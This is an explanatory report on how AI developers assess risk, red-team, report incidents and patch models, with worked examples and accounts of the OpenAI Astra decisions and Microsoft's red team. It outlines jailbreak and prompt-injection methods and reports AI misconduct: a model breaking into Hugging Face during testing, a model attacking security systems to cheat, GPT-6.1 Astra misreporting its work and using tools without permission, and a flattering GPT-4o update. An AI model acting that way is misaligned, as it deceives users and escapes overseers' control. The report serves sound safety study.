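# Risk assessment, red-teaming, incident reporting and patching by generative AI developers

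## How a generative AI system gets from its developer to the people it affects

Generative AI systems produce text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to a request. Each system runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. During long training on existing text and images, a computer adjusts these numbers until the output becomes useful. Few organisations have the money and hardware to train a leading model, so many generative AI products run on a model someone else made. A developer is an organisation that trains a model and releases it or offers it as a service. A deployer is a business or institution that builds a product on another organisation's model.

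Generative AI systems can give dangerous advice, help a fraudster write to victims, or produce a degrading picture of a real person. Developers try to limit such harm through four practices. Risk assessment means working out what a system could do wrong, and how badly, before people use it. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the system fail so that the developer can fix the failure. Incident reporting means recording what goes wrong in use and telling people who can act on it. Patching means changing a released system to remove a known failure. Several organisations each control part of the system, and how well these practices work depends on who controls which part.

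### The supply chain

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) lists seven kinds of actor: suppliers of computing power, suppliers of training data, model developers, hosting services that give others access to models, "downstream developers" who adapt a model, distribution platforms such as app stores, and users. One company can fill several roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs a store for applications that use them.

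The paper's "downstream developers" are a narrower group than deployers because they exclude businesses that use a model as is. The group is still large. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, reportedly hosted over 900,000 by early 2025, many of them apparently modified versions of earlier models. Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI's models grew from about 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to more than 18,000 by the end of the year.

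### One question from a homework app

In a hypothetical case, a fourteen-year-old types a chemistry question into a homework app. The small company that runs the app pays an AI developer for access to the developer's model through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

Before passing on the student's question, the app adds system instructions that the student never sees. These tell the model to stick to school subjects, explain the steps and not simply hand over the answer. The app may also attach an identifier for the student, which OpenAI recommends in its API documentation but does not require. The identifier is a scrambled version of an email address or user number, and it lets OpenAI block one abusive user without cutting off the whole app.

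The request then reaches the developer's platform, where it may be checked by classifiers, separate programs that score text for signs of forbidden content. When a filter on Google's Gemini API blocks a request, the app receives an error code instead of an answer. OpenAI sometimes delays the start of an answer while it runs extra checks on a user who may be breaking its rules.

If the request passes, the model generates an answer. The student may want just the answer when the app's instructions call for the steps. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company trains its models to settle such conflicts. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, ranks instructions in a "chain of command", with OpenAI's rules above the deployer's and the deployer's above the user's. The platform may also check the finished answer, and the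 app may then run its own filter before the student reads anything.

The app also affects people who never open it, such as the teacher who marks the homework or a classmate who appears in a photograph the student uploads. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such people indirect stakeholders. It gives the example of a doctor who uses a model to take clinical notes. The patient, the patient's family and the insurer all have a stake in what the model writes, though none of them uses it.

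### Protections in the model and around it

Developers can put protections in two places, one of which is the model itself. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two main kinds of these model-level safeguards. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. They can also train the model's behaviour, by giving it examples of good refusals to imitate or by rewarding the answers that human or AI raters prefer.

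A model-level safeguard is present in every product that uses the model, including the homework app and the developer's own products, but it has known weaknesses. Filtering pathogen research out of the training data makes the model less useful for vaccine work, and the model can sometimes piece together what was removed. Behavioural training leaves the underlying ability in place, and the Forum notes that further training on a few dozen harmful examples is sometimes enough to undo the safeguard.

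Platform-level safeguards surround the model: system instructions, filters, account checks, rate limits (caps on how many requests one account can send) and monitoring. Anthropic showed how much these can matter in June 2026, when it launched one underlying model as two products. Claude Fable 5, for general use, came with classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or about copying the model's abilities, and send them to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of vetted organisations, had some of those safeguards lifted. The company kept the arrangement for the versions it announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). So the name of a model is not enough to tell what protection a user has. (With an open-weight model, whose parameters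 anyone can download, the developer's platform may drop out of the chain altogether.)

### What a deployer can change, and what it cannot see

For the company behind the homework app, the protections fall out roughly like this:

| Protection | Where it sits | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Model | Developer |
| Hard rules, such as no help with making a bomb | Model | Developer |
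| Defaults, such as tone and level of detail | Model | Deployer and user, by instruction |
| Core filters, such as those for child safety | Platform | Developer |
| Adjustable content filters | Platform | Deployer |
| The app's instructions, age checks and own filters | Around the model, in the app | Deployer |

According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API has adjustable filters for harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). All of them are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though a deployer could easily assume they are on. Google says this is because the model is already safe enough for most uses. A homework company that never turns them on therefore relies on the model's training, the fixed core protections and any safeguards it builds itself.

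Even when turned on, the filters act on the probability that content is unsafe and do not account for how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" may score as more probably unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many readers would think the second sentence is worse. Google tells deployers to test to find the right filter level.

The division of labour is clearest in how users' ages are handled. Suppose the student asks the same question in ChatGPT, OpenAI's own app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company places anyone it estimates to be under 18 in a version that handles self-harm, eating disorders, violence and sexual content more strictly, and parents can link accounts and receive some safety notifications. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its automated systems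 make mistakes.

A company that reaches minors through the API has to arrange much of this for itself. OpenAI's *Under 18 API Guidance* requires it to take reasonable steps to keep content safe and age-appropriate. These may include content filters, monitoring with a way to escalate high-risk conversations, and age checks where the use calls for them. OpenAI reserves the right to audit such companies and can suspend those that repeatedly fall short. The Model Spec contains additional hard rules for users under 18. But OpenAI points out that a model has only the current conversation to work from, and rarely has information about who is asking or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The model may therefore not apply those rules if nothing in the request indicates that the student is fourteen.

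Deployers cannot see much of the rest. The Model Spec is public, but it describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully match. It also leaves out some internal policy distinctions and the details of training. Williams and colleagues argue that a company with such partial knowledge will find it hard to notice the risks it adds when it modifies a model. They cite 2023 experiments by Qi and colleagues, in which further training on harmless, commonly used datasets accidentally weakened a model's safety training. A homework company that trained its model further on textbooks could weaken it in the same way without noticing. The developer, in turn, cannot foresee every use that thousands of deployers will find.

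The deployer also doesn't control whether the model stays available. OpenAI introduced safety checks with GPT-5 under which it warns an organisation whose requests repeatedly cross a high-risk threshold. If those requests continue, OpenAI ends the organisation's access, usually after seven days. A deployer can also lose access for reasons unrelated to its app. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after launch and later restored it. *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026) attributes the suspension to government directives.

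### The four practices as a loop

The practices form a cycle: assess, attack, release, detect, report, fix, and assess again. Each step produces something that the next one needs.

Risk assessment produces a list of possible harms, a judgement of how likely and how serious each one is, and a plan for safeguards. Members of the Frontier Model Forum do this in two stages for the most serious risks. They first test whether the model has abilities that could enable severe harm. If it does, they add safeguards, test them, and decide whether the remaining (residual) risk is acceptable.

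Red-teamers choose their targets from the list. They produce working attacks and measure how often each one succeeds. The developer uses these results to repair the safeguards and revise its estimate of residual risk. If that estimate is low enough, the developer releases the model. Deployers should then receive documentation of what the model is for and where it fails.

Once the system is in use, monitoring and complaints reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Investigators work out what happened and whether it was an incident, in which the system caused harm or broke its limits, or a near miss, which could have become an incident. Engineers use the investigators' report to decide what to patch. After the patch, testers repeat the old tests to see whether fixed failures have come back or new ones have appeared. The next assessment includes whatever the first one missed.

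The launch of Fable 5 followed this pattern fairly closely. Anthropic had tested its strongest models on one step in designing the harmless viruses that deliver gene therapies, and found that they outperformed specialised biology models. It concluded that its existing block on a narrow set of bioweapons questions might no longer be enough, and widened the block to most requests in biology and chemistry. Outside testers then attacked the filters for more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty, which pays people for the flaws they find. They did not produce a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of forbidden request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic released the model anyway, with filters it described as stricter than ideal, and began keeping all traffic for 30 days to catch new attacks and find harmless requests that the filters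 had wrongly blocked.

Detection depends on people being able to report problems, and some people in the chain have better ways to do so than others. *PAI's Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, a framework from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, separates minimum practices from recommended extras. For specialised models with open release, the minimum includes clear feedback channels for app makers and direct users, while seeking out people whom the system affects indirectly is an extra. In the homework case, the student can press a button to report a problem, but the classmate in the photograph may have no way to report one.

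### Three kinds of failure

What investigators look for, and what engineers can do about it, depends on the kind of failure.

The first is misuse, where a person intends to do harm. For example, a student might get the homework app to write messages for blackmailing a classmate. The system did what the user asked, and the developer's fault is that a safeguard failed to stop it. Developers can respond with better refusals, classifiers and account blocks, designed on the assumption that the user will try again.

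In a malfunction, nobody intends harm. The student asks whether an experiment is safe to try at home, and the app says yes even though the mixture gives off a poisonous gas. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, argues that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, can drastically reduce the risk of mistakes because no adversary is working against it. However, CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that safeguards in current systems have lowered failure rates, but not by enough for many high-stakes uses.

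The remaining kind concerns agents, systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. Suppose the homework app can log in to the school's website. The student asks for a draft essay, and the agent writes it but also submits it, replacing the version the student had already handed in. The harm comes from the unauthorised submission rather than the essay's content, so filters on the text would miss it. Limiting what the agent can access and requiring confirmation before it does anything irreversible would address this more directly.

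Published schemes define these categories differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarised by Inside Privacy, counts any system operating outside its intended parameters as a malfunction, which would include the runaway agent. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates mistakes from misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its developer did not intend. An unauthorised submission could be either, and the investigator may not be able to tell which from the event alone. Some cases combine two categories, as when an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent follows them.

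### Where the practices came from

All four practices are older than generative AI. Risk assessment draws most on safety engineering, in which engineers of systems such as aircraft and chemical plants list hazards, reduce them, and record why they consider the remaining risks tolerable. Some AI developers are now experimenting with a version of the "safety case" used in that field, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

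Red-teaming began in military exercises and came to AI largely through software security, which also gave AI developers bug bounties and the practice of releasing patches. These methods fit AI imperfectly because a model's behaviour is spread across its parameters, so developers can't find and rewrite the faulty lines as a programmer usually can in ordinary software. The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeatedly correcting for jailbreaks can make a model refuse legitimate medical questions.

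Social media companies had meanwhile developed content moderation: written rules on what to allow, automatic filters, and queues of flagged material for human reviewers. AI developers adopted these methods and some of the same working conditions. Ziems and colleagues point out that the workers who search models for harmful output before release, like content moderators, often spend long periods looking at toxic or disturbing material, which raises serious questions about the effect on their mental health.

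## Risk assessment: what developers examine before release and how they decide

Suppose a developer wants to let its chatbot's users edit uploaded photographs by typing instructions. Before release, the company has to work out how the feature could hurt people, how often that might happen, and whether the protections are good enough. It then releases the feature, releases it with limits, or delays it.

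The work has nine steps. The roles in the table are simplified from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether its most capable models are safe to deploy. A Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across OpenAI reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which top leadership can approve or reject. A board committee oversees the decision.

| Step | Input | Output | Who decides |
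|---|---|---|---|
| List hazards | Product plan, past complaints, expert advice | Hazards to assess | Safety team |
| Write scenarios | Hazard list | Chains of events from cause to harm | Safety team; advisory group approves |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Scenarios, data on use | A rough rate and seriousness for each | Safety team |
| Set a threshold | Estimates, law, company policy | A line that triggers safeguards or blocks release | Advisory group, leadership |
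| Test the model | Model with its refusals removed | Report on what it can do | Advisory group |
| Test the safeguards | Complete system | Report on how well they work | Advisory group |
| Judge residual risk | Both reports | Recommendation | Advisory group |
| Decide on release | Recommendation | Release, limits or delay | Leadership |
| Reassess | Changes to the product, new evidence | Old result confirmed, or a new assessment | Advisory group |

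### From a hazard to a threshold

All the numbers for the photo editor are invented, to show the arithmetic.

The safety team starts by listing hazards. Users could forge identity documents, fake an injury for an insurance claim, or make sexual images of real people without their consent. The tool could also cause unintended harm, for example by lightening people's skin when they ask it to improve a portrait.

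"Sexual images" is too vague a risk to test, so the team writes out a chain of events. A man copies a colleague's photograph from the company website, uploads it and asks the tool to undress her. The model generates the image and the filter doesn't catch it. He posts the picture in a group chat, other people copy it, and she can't get it back. The developer could break the chain at the request, the model's response or the filter, but can do little once the picture has left the platform.

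The team expects users to make 20 million edits a week. Based on experience with the company's older image generator, it guesses that one request in 2,000 will be an attempt to undress a real person, or 10,000 a week. It rates the severity as high because the damage is hard to undo.

The company then decides that it will not release the feature if it expects more than ten such images a week, or one for every 1,000 attempts. It sets a separate, stricter limit for images of children. The company chooses the number ten by judging, rather than calculating, how much harm to other people it is prepared to cause. The people who may end up in the pictures have no part in that judgement.

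Developers can rarely estimate how often a model will contribute to a catastrophe, because nobody has data on events such as people using AI to start epidemics. Instead, they usually set the threshold by what the model can do. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It rates a model "Critical" if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself when connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model.

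### Testing the model, then the safeguards

Testers first switch the safeguards off to see what the model can do without them. They send the photo editor 1,000 undressing requests, and it complies with 800. At that rate, 10,000 attempts a week would produce 8,000 images, so the feature needs safeguards.

OpenAI tests for its most serious risks in a similar way. It uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best supporting software available, and treats the result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, since users may later find better ways to draw them out. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If these leave doubt, the advisory group can ask for a "deep dive", which may involve expert attackers or laboratory studies.

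The photo company now trains its model to refuse and adds a filter that checks each finished image. The model complies with 5% of attempts, and the filter catches 90% of the images that result:

10,000 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 50 images a week

That is five times the limit. This estimate may also be too low, because it assumes the filter works as well on images that slip past the model's refusals as on others. If one unusual kind of request gets past both, the true number is higher. Testers therefore need to attack the complete system as well as measure each part.

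The company decides to block all changes to clothing in photographs of real people, although this will annoy customers who only want to try on a jacket. Testers then attack the new system 1,000 times and never succeed. When *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. For 1,000 attempts that is 0.3%, or 30 images a week. The company needs about 3,000 attempts without a success to support its limit of 0.1%. Even then, real users may try things that the testers did not think of.

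### Deciding what risk to accept

If all 3,000 of the testers' attempts fail, the residual risk is up to about ten images a week, or roughly 500 a year, assuming the guess about users' behaviour is right. The advisory group might recommend opening the feature to 1% of users at first and giving people who don't use the chatbot a way to report a picture of themselves. The leadership still has to decide whether photo editing is worth the remaining risk.

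OpenAI's advisory group works from two documents. The Capabilities Report contains the model's test results. The Safeguards Report describes each route to severe harm, the protections against it, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk and any known gaps. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions.

OpenAI's standard is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and much depends on how the group applying it interprets "sufficiently". The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argued that the framework was not much of a commitment because OpenAI had not stated how sure it must be that safeguards work.

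The approval covers only what the testers examined, so if the photo company later adds video or lets deployers loosen the filter, it can no longer rely on the old figures. OpenAI reassesses a model when a significant change, such as letting customers train the model further or publishing its parameters, makes the earlier reports out of date. Small updates need a new assessment only if they bring an unexpectedly large increase in ability. This rule could miss an update that makes a model behave worse without making it more capable, such as the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 because it flattered users.

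### How a short list of hazards produces a false pass

Suppose the photo company had listed only the three risks that OpenAI's 2025 framework tracks most closely: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A photo editor helps with none of these, so it would have passed every test. The company would have released it without the extra safeguards, and it would have produced 8,000 sexual images of real people a week. The testers would have missed this without making any mistakes, because nobody had asked them to check for sexual images.

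OpenAI deliberately keeps its list of risks short. To qualify, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts a harm as severe only if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Sexual images of colleagues would not meet that definition, however many there were. OpenAI says its other safety work covers lesser harms, but a customer cannot infer from a product passing the framework whether it would generate such images.

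A badly worded hazard can have the same effect as a missing one. If developers list a hazard as "nudity", testers will prompt the model for nudity and engineers will build a filter to detect it. The filter may score very well and still let through a degrading picture of a colleague in underwear.

OpenAI made a related mistake in 2026, when one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, during testing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Any system that ties safeguards to estimated ability has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates a model may leave off the monitoring that would have exposed the error.

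A developer can reduce this problem by searching for hazards that are not on its list, for example by giving testers time to explore without a set target. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that most frameworks contained almost no commitment to look for previously unknown risks.

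### The NIST profile, the EU code and company frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its generative AI profile in July 2024 as a companion to its general guide to AI risk. The profile is the broadest of the three main versions of the process. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including help with weapons, invented facts, privacy violations, bias, and obscene or degrading content. It then suggests actions under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping roughly covers hazards and scenarios, measuring covers the tests, and managing covers the decision and what follows it.

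The profile is voluntary, and both developers and deployers can use it. A company that followed it would have put the photo editor's worst hazard on its list. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to tolerate, so the company would still have had to set its own number.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, has a safety and security chapter for developers of the most capable models, who can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over AI; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and society, which might include mass production of sexual images. They write scenarios, estimate the risk, and compare it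 with acceptance criteria set in advance. They may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable.

The EU restricts the form of the acceptance criteria but does not supply them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, quotes the rule. Developers must divide each risk into measurable tiers, based at least partly on what the model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Developers therefore have to describe the next level of danger before their model reaches it. Signatories must also give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so a regulator can read their reasoning.

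Company frameworks are usually the narrowest version but the most specific about dangerous abilities. By December 2025, METR had found twelve companies with published frameworks. Nine set capability thresholds, nine described conditions for halting a release, and eight described conditions for halting development. The hazards that came up most often were biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. (Cohere, which took a different approach, listed malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code.)

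These thresholds are hard to compare, even for the same hazard. OpenAI asks whether a model helps a novice make a known biological or chemical threat. Google DeepMind asks whether it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to increase the expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To apply Google DeepMind's test, assessors must also estimate how many people would try and how much damage they would do. A model could therefore meet OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies had the same test results.

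A developer can use all three versions together. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how its practices match European and Californian rules, while the Preparedness Framework still sets the company's own thresholds for the most serious risks.

### OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026

OpenAI had to apply its highest threshold, Critical, for the first time in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. The 2025 framework had only a stopgap, which required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

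The update came late. On 18 August OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. Most of the text dated from 2023 and no longer suited the systems the company was building, as Constantin reported. It also paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. New monitoring, designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, added about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that can block a model before staff start using it internally. (Alignment here means how reliably a model does what people want and stays within the limits they set.)

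In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

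OpenAI then had to show that the safeguards were strong enough. In tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Testers also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI judged that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organisations and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days.

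These results show a large improvement, but a refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the jailbreaks got past the model itself, so OpenAI's case also depends on its filters, monitoring and account restrictions. The tests found no cheating, which rules out a high rate of it, but by the 3/*n* rule, how low the rate must be depends on the number of tests.

Whether OpenAI followed its own framework is also debatable. It continued some smaller-scale work after the two-week pause and restarted its large training run on 28 August. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the threshold, this seems to fall short of the required halt, unless OpenAI had already specified adequate safeguards by then. If only the formal finding counts, the obligation to halt began on 1 September, the same day OpenAI declared the safeguards sufficient. Under either reading, OpenAI already had a Critical model while it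 was still working out what such a model needed.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that it was worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and at asking permission before going ahead with tasks. She said it sometimes used outside tools and services without permission when this might be unsafe.

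Neither problem involved crossing a capability threshold. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model to date and had justified the release partly by showing that the model stayed within its authorised task. That evidence could not justify releasing a successor that strayed more often. The case supports repeating alignment tests on every new version, including apparently modest updates. OpenAI expects future models to be more capable still and said it would concentrate on making them safer.

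### How much the process can be trusted

Many of the likelihoods are guesses, including the photo company's estimate that one request in 2,000 would be abusive. Developers can check whether a different guess would change the decision. If the true share were five times higher, the unprotected tool would produce 40,000 images a week instead of 8,000. Both numbers are far too high, so the company needs safeguards either way. With safeguards, however, the upper estimate would rise from ten images a week to 50, and the feature would fail. A limited first release would help because the company could soon replace its guess with a count of real attempts.

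Some harms, such as a pandemic, cannot be tested in a small trial. Capability thresholds partly address this because testers can examine what a model can do without knowing how many people would misuse it. But someone still has to decide where to set the threshold. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Two careful assessors could then look at the same results and disagree about whether the model had passed.

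Critics also object that developers set their own thresholds and make money when a model passes. In August 2026, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were strong enough for it not to slow down, OpenAI paused some of its work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies may have been right, since their models and safeguards differ, but there was no common standard to judge them by.

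Competition can also lower thresholds. OpenAI allows itself to reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions constrain OpenAI, but Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could all weaken their standards together.

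In the developers' defence, they know their models best, and publishing a threshold lets other people notice when it changes. The law is also starting to hold companies to their written commitments. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Such fines give companies a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, announced assessments in which METR and three other outside organisations examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI also scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned launch, which suggests that it does not treat its tests as a formality. Developers can still choose lenient thresholds, however.

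The last objection is that preparing for catastrophes can draw attention away from more common harms. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined a Critical level of persuasion as content powerful enough to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The company removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, as reported in Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI argued that many of these problems needed society-wide solutions, and said it would address them through its rules for model behaviour, its usage policies and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the need for a wider response did not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. The EU code now requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation.

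OpenAI's reason for the high bar is that the gravest risks should get attention in proportion to their size. There is a good case for this, because a developer can learn from complaints about common harms but may get no second chance after a catastrophe. But learning from complaints does not undo the harm to the woman whose picture is circulating at work, and the developer learns from her case only if somebody reports it. A developer can guard against both kinds of harm. Misleading a user about which tasks are finished is an everyday failure, and it helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The photo company could make its limit of ten images a week just as binding by writing it down before launch and refusing to release a feature that exceeds it.

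## Red-teaming: attacking a system to find its failures

A risk assessment lists things that could go wrong. Red-teamers try to make those things happen and look for failures that aren't on the list. They may play a fraudster, a stalker, a bored teenager or an ordinary user having a bad day.

Microsoft has had an AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 80 exercises the team had carried out by October 2024. The team at first looked mainly for security weaknesses, but increasingly tested for harmful content as well after Microsoft started building chatbots and assistants into its products.

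### How an exercise runs

Microsoft's red-teamers choose which harms to investigate based on what the system can do and where people will use it, then work backwards to the ways someone could cause them. For the photo editor, they might start with a sexual picture of a colleague circulating at work. A user could get that picture by asking for it directly, disguising the request, or making several edits that each look innocent, so the team would plan attacks of each kind.

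A red-teaming plan depends on the product as well as the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues compare a creative writing assistant with a tool that summarises patients' records. Both could run on the same model, but the medical tool could do far more harm. The model's abilities also matter, because testers would waste time sending encoded requests to a small model that cannot decode them.

The team also has to decide what its imaginary attacker can reach. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) classifies attackers by this access. People who can only type requests may try jailbreaks. People who control a web page or email that the model will later read can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in that material. People who can supply training data can try to corrupt the model. If the homework app only answers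 typed questions, its testers can concentrate on jailbreaks. Once it can open web pages and log in to the school's site, they need to test for prompt injection too.

Testers often get more access than a real attacker would. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private organisations attacked the model before its release, using a test version that showed which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has had deeper access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI gave it unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, internal policy on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off some protections during the tests. Switching off protections lets testers check each layer separately, because a strong filter can otherwise hide a weak one behind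 it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. One model that accepted both text and pictures usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the request was inside a picture. In another exercise, the weak point was an outdated software component in a video-processing service, which could have let an attacker reach Microsoft's internal systems. A team that tested only the model would have missed it. Engineers updated the component and isolated it from the network.

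Some of Microsoft's tests involved no attacker. The team posed as users who had lost a loved one or who talked about harming themselves. It also asked an image generator for pictures of secretaries and bosses, without mentioning gender, to see which genders it would depict. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when somebody works to extract it.

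### Deciding what counts as a failure

A tester can usually reproduce a security flaw in ordinary software and show what it exposes. Generative models are harder to judge because the same request may produce one harmful answer and then nine harmless ones. Microsoft's testers therefore sent each request in the gender test to the image generator 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

People also disagree about what is harmful, so testers need a written policy to judge against. Another AI model can apply the policy in simple cases, such as spotting explicit sexual content. Bullwinkel and colleagues found AI judges less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons, where specialists had to assess the answers.

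The team then ranks its findings. OpenAI assesses each jailbreak by how much forbidden help it unlocks and how much it damages the model's performance. A jailbreak is less dangerous if it makes the model's answers useless. For cyber jailbreaks, testers measure the damage with ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve exploiting known software flaws. They start with a small selection of the tasks and run the full set on jailbreaks that look serious.

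The four private organisations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them. OpenAI's searches had the advantage of access to the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. The outside organisations' results therefore do not show that Astra had no serious jailbreaks.

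Finally, the red-teamers hand over their findings. OpenAI asks outside testers for the full record of each attack so its staff can reproduce it. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for fixing them. AISI also leaves the repairs to the developer. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Xander Davies, the head of its red team, says in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Testers can then repeat the old attacks. When OpenAI did this with Astra, it found no significant return of past jailbreaks.

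### What different attackers find and miss

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six red-teaming exercises, most of them run by AI companies, and reviewed 104 research papers. The attackers in the exercises were handpicked experts, members of the public, or other AI models.

Experts usually had the most freedom. Two of the six reports describe testing that went on for six or seven months before release. Experts can also tell whether a dangerous-looking answer would work, which most people cannot do for a laboratory procedure. But they tend to look for problems in their own fields, so a developer that recruits virologists and hackers may learn nothing about risks related to eating disorders.

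Crowdworkers and volunteers bring more varied experience but have less time. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, these participants spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and those at live events could do only one. Some crowdworkers kept attacking the same weakness because it gave quick results, so harder problems may have gone untested. One exercise still produced a public collection of 38,961 attacks that other developers can use. Feffer and colleagues suggest giving a crowd more time and looser instructions, a combination that none of the six exercises included.

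Any red team can also miss problems in languages and cultures it doesn't know. Microsoft tested its Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. It had done the later training, including safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. Bullwinkel and colleagues call for more research on languages with less training text, and say that testers may have to redefine harm for different political and cultural settings.

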